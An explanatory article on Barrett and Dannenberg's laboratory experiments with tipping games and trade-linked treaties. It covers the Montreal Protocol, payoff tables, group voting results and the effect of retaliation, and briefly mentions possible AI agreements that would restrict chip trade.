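# Laboratory tests of treaties that restrict trade with outsiders, and their bearing on AI agreements

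## Why a treaty might restrict trade with countries that stay out

Some treaties restrict trade between members and non-members to make staying out costly. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, bans its members from trading ozone-destroying chemicals with non-members. Economists have also proposed trade penalties for a climate treaty. Some proposed agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) would deny advanced chips to non-members, or block imports of the goods and services that non-members make with AI.

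Few treaties have restricted trade with countries that stay out, so there is little evidence of how countries respond to such rules. Scott Barrett, an economist at Columbia University, and Astrid Dannenberg of the University of Kassel tested the rules on groups of people in a laboratory. Nobody has run a comparable experiment on an AI agreement, so anything their results suggest about AI is an inference.

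### Public goods and free riders

A global public good, such as a stable climate or an intact ozone layer, is a benefit that every country enjoys whether or not it contributed. Since nobody can exclude a country that contributed nothing, each country has a reason to be a free rider and let the others contribute.

Small numbers make the problem easier to see. Five countries have 5 units each. A country can keep its 5 units or spend them on the public good, and a country that spends them produces a benefit of 2 units for every one of the five, itself included. (The numbers come from Barrett and Dannenberg (2015), in *Tipping versus Cooperating to Supply a Public Good*.) What a country ends up with depends on its own choice and on how many of the other four contribute:

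| Other countries that contribute | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It contributes | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| It does not contribute | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 | 13 |

A country that contributes gives up 5 units and gets back 2, so it loses 3 in every column. But its 5 units produce 10 for the group. Each country ends up with 10 if all five contribute, but only 5 if none does. Economists call this kind of game a prisoners' dilemma.

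A player's best response is the choice that earns it the most, given what the others do. In the table, the best response is always to keep the money. A Nash equilibrium is an outcome in which every player's choice is a best response to the others' choices, so no player can gain by changing its own choice alone. The only Nash equilibrium here is the one where nobody contributes, although all five countries would prefer the outcome where everybody does.

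A government can tax its people to pay for a public good, but there is no equivalent between countries. Barrett, in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, stresses that no third party can effectively enforce agreements between states, and that a state is free to stay out of a treaty or to leave one after giving notice. Promises alone have a poor record. In 1988 a conference in Toronto called for a 20 per cent cut in the world's carbon dioxide emissions by 2005, and Austria, Denmark, Italy and Luxembourg each pledged to make that cut in their own emissions. None of them did, according to Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, and by 2004 global emissions had risen by 32 per cent. Governments miss targets for many reasons, but these countries faced the same incentives as in the table, since a cut was expensive for the country that made it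 and brought that country little benefit.

A treaty without penalties can improve on this, though usually not by much. If members are free to leave but otherwise decide together what is best for the group, they will contribute only when there are at least three of them, since with the numbers above a contribution costs 5 and brings 2 to each member. In a treaty of three, each member gets 6. If one left, the other two would stop contributing, because each contribution would bring them only 4 in total, and the deserter would get 5, so it stays. In a treaty of four, each member gets 8, but one that left would get 11 because the other three would keep contributing, so it leaves. The treaty therefore settles at three members, and Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, note that with these values it would have three members however many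 more countries there were. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), Barrett had already concluded more generally that treaties that have to enforce themselves achieve little when many countries share the resource. The result is often described as a choice between "broad but shallow" and "deep but narrow" treaties, the wording of VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions*.

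### Why trade agreements are easier to enforce

In the standard model, trade between two countries is also a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does best when it taxes the other's goods while its own exports enter the other's market freely, and worst when the positions are reversed. Both prefer free trade to a pair of tariffs, but if they set tariffs only once, both would impose them.

Trade, by contrast, is bilateral. Barrett and Dannenberg describe a multilateral trade agreement as a collection of two-player dilemmas, one for each pair of countries, so five countries would have ten. Within a pair, the injured country knows who injured it and can put up a barrier against only that country. If the two expect to go on trading, the prospect of retaliation gives each a reason to keep its own tariffs down.

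The United States imposed tariffs on imported steel in 2002, and the European Union complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose panels ruled the tariffs illegal. The United States kept them. WTO rules then allowed the EU to retaliate, and it drew up a list of American products that included citrus fruit from Florida, a contested state in the coming presidential election. In December 2003, shortly before the European tariffs were due to begin, President George W. Bush lifted the American ones. Barrett treats this as enforcement working as it should, since the threat alone was enough. He concedes that it worked late. The United States had still found it worthwhile to break the rules, probably because so much time passes before a victim can retaliate.

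Countries have difficulty punishing a free rider on a public good. If one country refuses to cut its emissions, the others can respond in kind only by cutting less themselves, which harms all of them. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, showed that the difficulty grows with the number of countries. If one country out of 200 defects, the other 199 must give up the benefits of their own cooperation to punish it, and they would usually do better to overlook the offence or negotiate a new deal. Potential defectors can foresee this. Barrett concluded that all countries can sustain full cooperation only when the total gains from it are small and the treaty therefore hardly matters.

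So countries have a way to enforce cooperation on trade but mostly lack one for public goods. In the lecture slides *Coercive Trade Agreements for Climate Change*, Barrett asks why free trade with a country shouldn't be conditional on its supplying the public good, an approach known as linkage. In an ordinary preferential trade deal, members lower tariffs among themselves and any harm to outsiders is a side effect, whereas under linkage they raise barriers against outsiders in order to harm them. Barrett and Dannenberg explain that the proposal takes this harsher form because tariffs were already low when they wrote, so a country stood to gain little from a further cut and lose a lot from an increase.

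### How a trade ban can make joining worthwhile

Barrett worked out the basic argument in *The strategy of trade sanctions in international environmental agreements* (1997). He found that a credible threat of trade sanctions can sustain full cooperation in supplying a public good, provided the treaty also sets a minimum level of participation. If the threat succeeds, every country joins and trade remains unrestricted.

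Suppose that each of the five countries that joins the treaty contributes to the public good and bans trade with outsiders, and that each ban reduces an outsider's payoff by 2 units. An outsider still receives 2 units of public good from each member but loses 2 units of trade with that member, so it ends up with 5 however many countries join. The table shows this alongside the payoff from joining, first if members lose nothing from the ban and then if a member loses 1 unit for each outsider it no longer trades with.

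| Other countries that have joined | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It stays out | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| It joins, and the ban costs members nothing | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| It joins, and the ban costs a member 1 per outsider | −2 | 1 | 4 | 7 | 10 |

Take the case where the ban is free for members. A country that would be alone in the treaty, or would have one partner, does better outside. With two or more partners it does better inside. The tipping point is the number of other participants above which joining becomes a country's best response, and here it lies at 1.5. (A market version of the same effect appears in Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*: as countries joined the Montreal Protocol, the refrigerant market open to outsiders shrank, until staying out made little sense.)

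Barrett and Dannenberg call a game like this a tipping game. It has two stable outcomes. If nobody has joined, a country that joins alone drops from 5 to 2, so nobody joins. If everybody has joined, a country that leaves drops from 10 to 5, so nobody leaves. No outcome in between is stable. With two members, for instance, each member would be better off outside and each outsider would be better off joining the two. The ban makes universal contribution stable, which promises could not do in the original dilemma, but the bad outcome, in which nobody joins, remains stable too.

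All five countries prefer 10 to 5, but each has to choose without being sure what the others will do. Suppose a country thinks that each of the other four is as likely to join as to stay out. On average it will then have two partners if it joins. If the ban is free for members, it can expect 6 from joining and 5 from staying out, so it joins. If the ban costs members 1 per outsider, it can expect only 4 from joining, so it stays out. Economists call an outcome risk-dominant if countries would choose it under this even-odds assumption. In the bottom row of the table, then, staying out is the safer choice for each country on its own, even though all would do best if all joined. In games of this simple form, staying out is risk-dominant when the tipping point exceeds half the number of other countries. In the bottom row the tipping point is about 2.3, and half of four is 2.

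The minimum level of participation in Barrett's argument deals with this risk. Treaties often include such a clause, called an entry-into-force threshold, which keeps the treaty from binding anyone until enough countries have signed. Suppose the threshold is three. A country that signs loses nothing if too few others follow, because the treaty never takes effect. Once three countries are bound, the payoffs in the bottom row give a fourth country 7 for joining and 5 for staying out, and a fifth 10 for joining and 5 for staying out.

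The threat of a trade ban works only if outsiders believe it. A ban usually also hurts the countries that impose it, and outsiders may retaliate with barriers against members, which makes joining even less attractive. Barrett thinks members of the Montreal Protocol had their own reason to carry out the ban, because production of the banned chemicals would otherwise have moved to countries outside the treaty. Members of treaties on other problems may not have such a reason. Barrett also warns that more severe punishments tend to be less credible, and that blunt trade restrictions in support of a treaty that outsiders consider unfair might just start a trade war. *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) makes the best-known climate proposal of this type, a club that penalizes non-members, and assumes that they do not retaliate.

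### Why test this in a laboratory

Countries negotiated the Montreal Protocol only once, with a trade ban, so nobody can observe how many would have joined without it. Comparing it with other treaties doesn't solve this, because the problems differ as well as the rules. Substitutes for ozone-destroying chemicals were fairly cheap, for example, but substitutes for fossil fuels were not. Barrett and Dannenberg cite the lack of a counterfactual as their reason for using laboratory experiments, where many groups can face the same payoffs and choose differently.

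Theory can identify the two stable outcomes of a tipping game, but it can't reliably predict which one a group of people will reach, or whether they will agree to play such a game at all. According to Barrett, a group that can link trade to a public good might link and gain, link and end up worse off, or refuse to link. Refusing might be a mistake, or it might spare the group a loss. An experimenter can observe the first two outcomes directly, and can make a fair guess about refusals from the results of groups that did link. The experiments have limited realism, though, because five people playing for modest sums are very different from five governments.

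Barrett and Dannenberg ran two experiments. In the first, circulated in 2015 and published in 2017, groups of five voted on whether to play a prisoners' dilemma or a tipping game. The dilemma offered the higher payoff if everybody cooperated, at least in one version, but gave nobody a reason to keep cooperating. Barrett and Dannenberg tested whether groups would see the advantage of the tipping game, and whether those that chose badly would later change their minds. In the second, circulated in 2019 and published in 2022, groups decided whether to link trade to the supply of a public good, knowing that outsiders would retaliate. The experiment tested whether groups do better when any single player can impose the link or when it takes a majority.

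## The first experiment: choosing between a tipping game and a dilemma

In their first experiment, Barrett and Dannenberg had groups of five students choose by majority vote between a tipping game and the dilemma in which each player holds 5 units. A group could change its choice in later votes.

The tipping game had no trade penalty, and the instructions didn't mention trade or countries. Students saw two payoff tables, labelled Game A and Game B. In Game B, a player who didn't contribute got 5 tokens whatever the others did. In a real treaty, something has to keep that payoff low, such as a trade ban or, in Barrett and Dannenberg's starting example, a technical standard that becomes worth adopting once many others use it. The students didn't have to penalize anyone, and nobody could retaliate. Barrett and Dannenberg added tariffs and retaliation only in their later experiment.

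### What the two games paid

The tipping game had two versions, named after the number of tokens each player gets if everyone contributes. In B-10 that is 10, the same as full cooperation pays in the dilemma. In B-8 it is only 8, because each contributor bears an extra cost of 2, so a group that chose B-8 could no longer reach the dilemma's best outcome. The extra cost represents a common drawback of rules that are easy to enforce. For example, a treaty that requires one particular technology is rarely the cheapest way to cut pollution, since a limit on emissions would let each country choose its own method.

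| Other players who contribute | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dilemma game, player contributes | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Dilemma game, player does not | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 | 13 |
| B-10, player contributes | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| B-8, player contributes | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| B-10 or B-8, player does not | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

B-10 has the same payoffs as the example treaty whose trade ban cost its members nothing, so its tipping point is also 1.5. In B-8, a player who contributes alongside *m* others gets 2*m* tokens and one who holds back gets 5, so the tipping point is 2.5. A player therefore does better by contributing only if at least two others contribute in B-10, or at least three in B-8.

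B-8 needs one more contributor than B-10, which makes it a good deal riskier. Suppose a player thinks that each of the other four will contribute with the same probability. Contributing then has the higher expected payoff if that probability exceeds 37.5 per cent in B-10 or 62.5 per cent in B-8. The risk-dominant outcome is therefore that everyone contributes in B-10 and nobody does in B-8.

Someone who compared only the rows of the table would vote for the dilemma. Whatever the five players do, the dilemma never pays any of them less than either tipping game does, and it often pays more. A tipping game is better only if it changes what people do. In the dilemma the average payoff is 5 tokens plus 5 times the share of players who contribute, so a group must keep more than 60 per cent of its members contributing to beat the 8 tokens that B-8 can deliver. Players had some reason to hope for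 that, because in decades of experiments many people have contributed in such games, at least at the start, although it cost them money.

### Votes as signals

The experiment took place at the University of Magdeburg in Germany with 300 undergraduates, who made up 20 groups in each of three treatments. In two of the treatments, called Vote-First, groups voted from the beginning, choosing between the dilemma and B-10 in one treatment and between the dilemma and B-8 in the other. A session had four phases, each consisting of a vote and five rounds of the winning game, so everyone played 20 rounds.

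Players sat at linked computers and knew each other only by number. They stayed in the same group throughout, and before starting they had to answer questions testing their understanding of the payoffs. A token was worth 10 cents. A player would earn €10 if nobody in the group ever contributed, €16 if everybody always contributed in B-8, and €20 if everybody always did so in the dilemma or in B-10.

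After each vote the players saw how every member had voted, which could help a group coordinate. Suppose three players vote for B-8 and two vote against. It makes sense to vote for B-8 only if you expect people to contribute in it, so the two opponents can infer that the three supporters mean to contribute. With three others contributing, an opponent gets 6 by contributing and 5 by holding back, so both opponents should contribute too. If everybody reasons like this, everybody gets 8.

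The supporters have to assume more about the other players than the opponents do. Each supporter can count on only two other supporters. In B-8 each needs three others, so at least one opponent must also work out what the vote implied. In B-10 two others are enough, and three supporters could rely on one another even if the opponents held back. Barrett and Dannenberg considered this reasoning unusually sophisticated, and expected some players to follow it and others to go by first impressions or guess.

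### How the groups voted

When the tipping game on offer was B-10, 11 of the 20 groups chose it at the first vote. Their members contributed 99 per cent of the time in that phase and earned an average of 9.8 tokens a round. In the nine groups that chose the dilemma, 31 per cent of players contributed in the first round and 9 per cent in the fifth, and the average payoff was 6.1 tokens. All nine switched to B-10 at the next vote. Every group played B-10 from then on, and virtually everyone contributed.

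Individuals' votes shifted more slowly than groups' votes. Individual support for B-10 rose from 57 per cent in the first vote to 91 per cent in the last. Only 3 of the 100 players voted for the dilemma every time.

B-8 was much less popular than B-10. All 20 groups began in the dilemma, and in each of the four phases significantly fewer groups played B-8.

| Choice between the dilemma and B-8 | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 | Phase 4 |
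| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Groups playing the dilemma | 20 | 18 | 16 | 11 |
| Share contributing in the dilemma | 39% | 24% | 26% | 10% |
| Average payoff in the dilemma | 7.0 | 6.2 | 6.3 | 5.5 |
| Groups playing B-8 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 9 |
| Share contributing in B-8 | – | 90% | 90% | 94% |
| Average payoff in B-8 | – | 7.2 | 7.1 | 7.5 |

The 2015 working paper gives two figures for the share of players who voted for B-8 at the start, 11 per cent in its main text and 14 out of 100 in a footnote. It reports an average of 4.5 votes per group for the dilemma in that phase, which fits 11 per cent better. At either rate, a group was very unlikely to contain three supporters by chance.

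Ten groups never tried B-8. Two tried it at the second vote, returned to the dilemma at the third, and went back to B-8 at the fourth. Four others switched at the third vote, though one later switched back, and another four waited until the last vote. In the groups that played B-8, all members were contributing by the end of each phase. The averages were 90 per cent because some players held back in the early rounds, which reduced the contributors' earnings.

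The experiment ended with 11 groups in the dilemma and nine in B-8, but seven of the 11 had chosen the dilemma by only three votes to two, so one changed vote would have moved each of them to the tipping game. Support for B-8 among individuals had risen strongly since the first vote, to 51 per cent. A fifth vote might well have moved more groups to B-8, though the experiment can't show how many.

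Groups in some other experiments accepted a second-best rule more readily. *The choice of institutions to solve cooperation problems* (Dannenberg and Gallier, 2019) reviews 39 studies in which players influence the rules before they play. In one of them, by Dal Bó and colleagues, groups of six chose between a dilemma played in pairs and a modified game that lowered all the payoffs but made cooperating the best response to anything the partner did. As in B-8, full cooperation paid less in the modified game than in the dilemma. When groups could vote before every round, the share choosing the modified game rose from 55 to 90 per cent over five votes.

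The difference is probably due partly to how much trust each game requires. Players in Dal Bó's modified game do best by cooperating even if they expect their partner to defect. In B-8, a player has to accept a lower maximum and believe that three of the other four will contribute. According to Dannenberg and Gallier, the main reasons groups fail to adopt rules that would help them include the cost of the rule, remaining incentives to free ride, and a lack of opportunities to learn. The rule in B-8 has a cost, and players had only four votes in which to learn.

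### Why some groups switched and others stayed

Barrett and Dannenberg argue that a group switches to B-8 only when two forces act together. Disappointment with the dilemma "pushes" the group away from it, and confidence that the others will contribute in the tipping game "pulls" the group towards that game.

The push is clear in the voting. No group in this treatment chose B-8 until it had spent a phase in the dilemma. Players who had just played the dilemma were more likely to vote for it again if they had earned more in it, even after controlling for their earlier votes. Groups that had contributed more in the dilemma were also more likely to stay in it.

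Moderate success in the dilemma could hold a group back. In the first round 62 per cent of players contributed, which gives an average payoff of about 8.1 tokens, slightly more than the best payoff in B-8. Only 5 per cent were contributing by the last round, but a group whose contributions fell gradually could believe that the decline was temporary. Barrett and Dannenberg call it a paradox that doing better in the dilemma made players worse off overall, because it delayed or prevented their move to a game that generally paid more.

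Some players may also have had a selfish reason to keep the dilemma. If two members of a group contribute and three don't, the contributors get 4 tokens each and the free riders get 9, for an average of 7, the same as in the first phase. The free riders earn more than the 8 they could get in B-8, and their three votes are enough to keep the dilemma. An early vote for the dilemma could therefore be in the voter's interest even if it was bad for the group. Nothing in the experiment shows that players voted for this reason, and it explains little about the last phase, when so few people contributed that free riders earned less than 8.

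Evidence for the pull comes from the first round after a group switched to B-8. Players who had voted for the switch were more likely to contribute than players who had voted against it, while how much a person had contributed in the dilemma made no significant difference. In groups that stayed in the dilemma, past contributions predicted new ones and votes did not. Supporters of B-8 therefore seem to have been the players who expected it to work, not simply the more generous ones. Opponents who held back after losing the vote had apparently not realized that the result made others likely to contribute.

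Players' answers to a questionnaire at the end suggest the same thing. Among players whose groups had tried B-8, 84 per cent said they had very much expected the others to contribute in it. Among those whose groups never tried it, only 38 per cent said so, and 30 per cent said the same about the dilemma, so their expectations barely differed between the two games. These answers are weaker evidence than the votes, because the players who had tried B-8 had already seen it succeed when they answered.

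Of the players who had spent all 20 rounds in the dilemma, 82 per cent would recommend it to a new group. They typically wished the newcomers a more cooperative group, blaming the people rather than the rules. Another player, who had tried both games, advised "Play A with people you know and trust" and recommended the tipping game for strangers.

The players who rejected B-8 did not seem to be worse at strategic thinking, which Barrett and Dannenberg had tested beforehand with a guessing game. Everyone in a session picked a number between 0 and 100, and €10 went to whoever came closest to two thirds of the average. A player who expects others to reason well picks a low number, because each step of reasoning lowers the target. The numbers people picked had no significant relation to how they later voted, and neither did their school grades or subject of study.

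### Groups that had to play both games first

In the third treatment, Play-First, every group had to play the dilemma for one phase and B-8 for another before voting. Ten groups started with the dilemma and ten with B-8. The groups then voted at the start of the third and fourth phases, as in the other treatments. The order in which they had played the games made no significant difference to how they voted.

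Experience made B-8 more popular. Fifteen of the 20 Play-First groups chose it at least once in their two votes, whereas only two of the 20 Vote-First groups chose it in their first two votes. Barrett and Dannenberg emphasize this comparison, which matches groups by the number of votes they had taken, but the Play-First groups had already played ten rounds before their first vote. In the last phase, when all groups had played equally long, 13 Play-First groups and nine Vote-First groups chose B-8, a much smaller gap.

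The five groups that never chose B-8 had all failed to coordinate when they had to play it. No group in Vote-First ever failed to coordinate in that game. Barrett and Dannenberg think the difference is probably due to the lack of a vote, which left players unable to show one another that they intended to contribute. They add that people may also behave differently in a game they haven't chosen themselves.

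After that failure, the five groups played the dilemma in both remaining phases, and only 8 per cent of their choices were contributions. They must have known by then how badly the dilemma went, which gave them a strong reason to leave it, but that wasn't enough without earlier success in B-8. All the groups that had coordinated in B-8 chose it again at least once, and none of those that had failed did.

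The five also passed up a chance to repair the damage once they could vote. A majority for B-8 would have shown everyone that at least three members were ready to contribute, a signal the group had lacked the first time. An early failure can thus put a group off a tipping game for good, even after the cause of the failure is gone.

Two Play-First groups returned to the dilemma for the last phase even though they had done well in B-8, probably hoping that everyone would go on contributing and earn 10. In the questionnaire, nine of their ten members recommended B-8 to new players, which suggests they regretted the switch.

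When groups did choose B-8 after trying both games, their members contributed at least 99 per cent of the time and averaged about 8 tokens. The average in groups playing the dilemma fell to between 5.5 and 5.8 tokens in the last phase.

### Whether the groups that stayed would have gained by switching

Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that the groups that ended up in the dilemma would "almost certainly" have done better in B-8. The average payoffs can't prove this, because the groups in Vote-First chose their own game. Dannenberg and Gallier give several reasons why people who adopt a rule may behave differently from people who reject it. The rule changes their incentives, but they may also have been different from the start, they learn something about their partners from the vote, and having decided for themselves may make them more cooperative. A group that rejected B-8 but had to play it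 anyway would face the new incentives, but the other reasons might not apply to it.

To deal with this, Barrett and Dannenberg compared players who voted for the dilemma and were outvoted with players who voted for it and got it. In the last phase the outvoted players earned 7.3 tokens on average in B-8, while the others earned 5.6 in the dilemma. The gap was similar among only the groups that had split three to two in either direction, which should resemble one another more closely. The outvoted players also earned more in the second and third phases, but those differences could be due to chance.

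Another comparison tracks the same people over time. Ten groups moved from the dilemma to B-8 at some point. Of the members who voted for the dilemma both before and after the move, three quarters earned more after it. This comparison is more convincing than one between separate groups because it removes fixed differences between people, but with so few groups the result is only weakly significant (*p* = 0.06). Contributions in the dilemma tended to fall over time, so a group's earnings before it switched probably overstate what it would have earned by staying.

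However, all of these players were in groups where a majority wanted B-8. The groups that stayed in the dilemma had no such majority, and a lone supporter can't coordinate with people who expect failure. Barrett and Dannenberg acknowledged that if enough members are pessimistic, failure in the tipping game becomes a self-fulfilling prophecy. In the summary of their 2015 working paper, they called the preference for the dilemma mistaken. In the 2017 journal version, they said only that groups which eventually chose the tipping game did better than those that stuck with the dilemma.

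Play-First offers a better test in one respect, because every group had to play B-8. Fifteen of the 20 groups coordinated, but the other five lost heavily, and on average groups earned slightly less in the compulsory phase of B-8 than in that of the dilemma: 6.3 tokens against 6.6 in the groups that began with the dilemma, and 6.8 against 7.5 in those that began with B-8. So imposing the tipping game on inexperienced groups did not raise their earnings straight away. Its advantage appeared later, as contributions in the dilemma collapsed and the groups that had chosen B-8 held steady.

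Switching therefore became a better bet as cooperation in the dilemma declined. Suppose that a switch to B-8 either succeeds, and everyone gets 8, or fails, and everyone stops contributing and gets 5. A group that averages 7 in the dilemma, as groups did in the first phase, should switch only if it thinks the chance of success is above 67 per cent. For a group that averages 5.5, as groups did in the last phase, the threshold is 17 per cent. The true thresholds are somewhat higher, because this calculation ignores what contributors lose before a failing group gives up. The early reluctance of many groups looks defensible, but the 11 groups still in the dilemma at the end had little to lose by trying B-8.

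## How the second experiment tied trade to a public good

In the first experiment, players received the tipping game as a table of payoffs, and no one had to impose a penalty. For the second, described in *The Decision to Link Trade Agreements to the Supply of Global Public Goods*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2022) used trade to create a tipping game. Players who contributed to the public good lost free trade with those who didn't, and vice versa.

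Politicians were already proposing links of this kind. In September 2018 President Emmanuel Macron of France urged the United Nations General Assembly to refuse new trade deals with any country that disregarded the Paris Agreement on climate change. Barrett and Dannenberg open their 2019 working paper with his remark, then ask whether such links would still help if outsiders retaliated with their own tariffs.

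### Trade and the public good on their own

In the model, identical countries all trade with one another. Each country receives a payoff from every trading partner, so a country with four partners receives four payoffs.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the experiment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *N* | Number of countries | 5 |
| α | What a country keeps if it doesn't contribute to the public good | 5 |
| β | What each contribution is worth to every country, the contributor included | 2 |
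| *a* | Trade payoff when a country taxes its partner's goods and the partner doesn't tax its goods | not needed |
| *b* | Trade payoff when neither taxes the other's goods | 3 or 1 |
| *c* | Trade payoff when both do | 0 |
| *d* | Trade payoff when the partner taxes the country's goods and it doesn't respond | not needed |
| *k* | Number of other countries that have joined the linked agreement | 0 to 4 |

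The trade payoffs run from *a*, the highest, down to *d*, the lowest, and for the public good, α is larger than β but smaller than β*N*, so both problems are prisoners' dilemmas. A free rider keeps α and forgoes β, so it gains α − β.

Countries get very different results on trade and the public good when they handle the two separately. Suppose the members of a trade agreement drop their tariffs on one another but keep them on outsiders. A country that joins gets *b* from each member and *c* from each outsider, while a country that stays out gets *c* from everyone. A country loses nothing by joining and gains as soon as there is one other member, so all countries join and trade is free. Contributions to the public good are voluntary in the model, as they are under the Paris Agreement, so in theory no country contributes.

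### Linkage when outsiders cannot retaliate

Under linkage, members contribute to the public good, trade freely with one another and tax outsiders' goods. Outsiders contribute nothing and trade freely among themselves. The model is easiest to follow if we first assume, as Nordhaus does, that outsiders don't retaliate.

Take a country that is deciding whether to join when *k* others already have. By joining it gives up the free-riding gain, α − β. Its payoff from each of the *k* members rises from *d* to *b*, because they stop taxing its goods. Its payoff from each of the remaining *N* − 1 − *k* countries rises from *b* to *a*, because it now taxes their goods and they don't respond. Joining therefore pays when

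(*b* − *d*)*k* + (*a* − *b*)(*N* − 1 − *k*) > α − β

The left side changes by the same amount with each new member, so only the first and last countries to join need checking. A country that joins alone gains (*a* − *b*)(*N* − 1) from taxing everyone else. A country that joins last gains (*b* − *d*)(*N* − 1), because nobody taxes its goods any more. Each gain may or may not exceed α − β, which gives four possible games. The last column shows what each game becomes once outsiders can retaliate.

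| Does it pay to join alone? | Does it pay to join last? | Game without retaliation | Game with retaliation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No | No | Dilemma game | Dilemma game |
| Yes | No | Chicken game | Dilemma game |
| No | Yes | Tipping game | Dilemma game, or tipping game with a higher tipping point |
| Yes | Yes | Game that everyone joins | Dilemma game or tipping game |

In a chicken game, countries want to join while there are still many outsiders to tax, but less so as the number of outsiders falls. Some countries end up inside and some outside, and none wants to switch. In a tipping game, which economists usually call a coordination game, countries become more willing to join as more others do.

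Nordhaus's simulations also produce full, partial and empty clubs, depending on the carbon tax and the tariff. Barrett and Dannenberg object that the simulations don't show which game produced a full club. In the game where everyone joins, a full club is the only stable outcome. In a tipping game, an empty club is stable too, so one can't infer what governments would do from a computer algorithm's selection of the full club.

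### What retaliation changes

Outsiders have a good reason to retaliate, because a country that faces a tariff gets *c* if it responds with its own and only *d* if it doesn't. Nordhaus avoids this problem by assuming that all countries agree beforehand to prohibit retaliation against the club. Barrett and Dannenberg don't think countries would keep such a promise, since a country holds back from tariffs only when it expects others to hold back in return.

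With retaliation, a country that joins gets *b* from each member and *c* from each outsider. If it stays out, it gets *c* from each member and *b* from each outsider. Joining now only swaps one set of trading partners for another: the country gains free trade with *k* members and loses it with *N* − 1 − *k* outsiders. Joining pays when the swap is worth more than free riding:

(*b* − *c*)(*k* − (*N* − 1 − *k*)) > α − β

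The payoffs *a* and *d* have dropped out because every tariff now meets a tariff in return. Solving for *k* gives

*k* > (*N* − 1)/2 + (α − β)/(2(*b* − *c*))

The right side is the tipping point. Its first term is half the number of other countries. When exactly half of them have joined, a country has as many free-trade partners if it joins as if it stays out, so trade gives it no reason to prefer either, but it would still lose α − β by contributing. More than half must therefore have joined before a country gains by joining, and the second term is how many more. That number grows with the gain from free riding and shrinks as free trade becomes more valuable. The denominator includes a 2 because each new member gives a country one more partner if it joins and one fewer if it stays out.

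A country that joins alone is now in a trade war with everybody and has also contributed to the public good, so no country gains by joining alone. That rules out the chicken game and the game in which everyone joins. Linkage produces a tipping game if avoiding a trade war with all the others is worth more than free riding, that is, if (*b* − *c*)(*N* − 1) > α − β. Otherwise it produces another dilemma.

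Joining is risky even in the tipping game. If every other country is equally likely to join or stay out, a country expects the same gains from trade either way, and joining adds the cost of contributing. Staying out is therefore always the risk-dominant outcome when outsiders retaliate. If outsiders can't retaliate, joining may be risk-dominant, because a country that joins can trade with both groups.

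An example shows how large the change can be. Barrett and Dannenberg gave no values to *a* and *d*, since retaliation made them irrelevant to the experiment. This example uses invented values for them, *a* = 4 and *d* = −1, and takes the others from the version of the experiment with valuable trade (*N* = 5, α = 5, β = 2, *b* = 3, *c* = 0). The table gives the difference between a country's payoff from joining and its payoff from staying out.

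| Other countries that have joined | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gain from joining, no retaliation | 1 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 |
| Gain from joining, with retaliation | −15 | −9 | −3 | 3 | 9 |

Without retaliation, a country always gains by joining, even if no others have joined. It collects an extra 1 from each of the four countries whose goods it taxes, and contributing costs it only 3. With retaliation, a country that joined alone would lose 15, and joining pays only once three others have joined. If *a* were 3.5 instead of 4, there would be a tipping game even without retaliation, but joining would pay with just one partner, compared with three under retaliation.

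### The two versions in the laboratory

Barrett and Dannenberg restricted the experiment to cases where linkage could work in theory, and always allowed for retaliation. Free trade with a partner was worth 3 tokens in the High version and 1 in the Low version, while the gain from free-riding was 3 tokens in both. The tipping point is 2 + 3/6 = 2.5 in High, so a player gains by joining only if at least three of the four others join. In Low it is 2 + 3/2 = 3.5, so all four others must join.

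With these numbers, linkage creates a tipping game only if free trade is worth more than 0.75 tokens per partner, so the Low version is not far above the minimum. Above 1.5 tokens, three others are enough to reach the tipping point, but no value would bring that number down to two.

Students chose between an unlinked game, labelled A, and a linked game, labelled B. The unlinked game guaranteed free trade with all four partners, which added 12 tokens to the ordinary dilemma payoffs in High and 4 in Low. Barrett and Dannenberg justify this guarantee with the theory that all countries would join a trade agreement anyway. Barrett explains in his slides that they assumed, for a similar reason, that outsiders in the linked game don't fight trade wars with one another.

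High version:

| Other players who contribute | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unlinked game, player contributes | 14 | 16 | 18 | 20 | 22 |
| Unlinked game, player does not | 17 | 19 | 21 | 23 | 25 |
| Linked game, player contributes | 2 | 7 | 12 | 17 | 22 |
| Linked game, player does not | 17 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 13 |

Low version:

| Other players who contribute | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
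| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unlinked game, player contributes | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 |
| Unlinked game, player does not | 9 | 11 | 13 | 15 | 17 |
| Linked game, player contributes | 2 | 5 | 8 | 11 | 14 |
| Linked game, player does not | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |

The tables match the formula. In the linked game of the High version, when *k* others contribute, a player gets 2 + 5*k* by contributing and 17 − *k* by not contributing. These payoffs are equal when *k* is 2.5. In the Low version, the payoffs are 2 + 3*k* and 9 + *k*, which are equal when *k* is 3.5.

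Students did not set tariffs or decide whether to retaliate, because the tables already included the trade barriers on both sides. A player who withheld a contribution in the linked game automatically entered a trade war with everyone who had contributed. The experiment could therefore test whether people would choose the link and get past the tipping point, but not whether members would impose the penalty or outsiders would retaliate.

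The High version has the same tipping point as B-8 in the first experiment, so a player should contribute if each of the others is more than 62.5 per cent likely to do so. In Low the threshold is 87.5 per cent. The last player to join gains only 1 token in Low, compared with 9 in High. This is partly because outsiders in Low do better as membership grows, losing 1 token of trade but gaining 2 tokens of public good with each new member.

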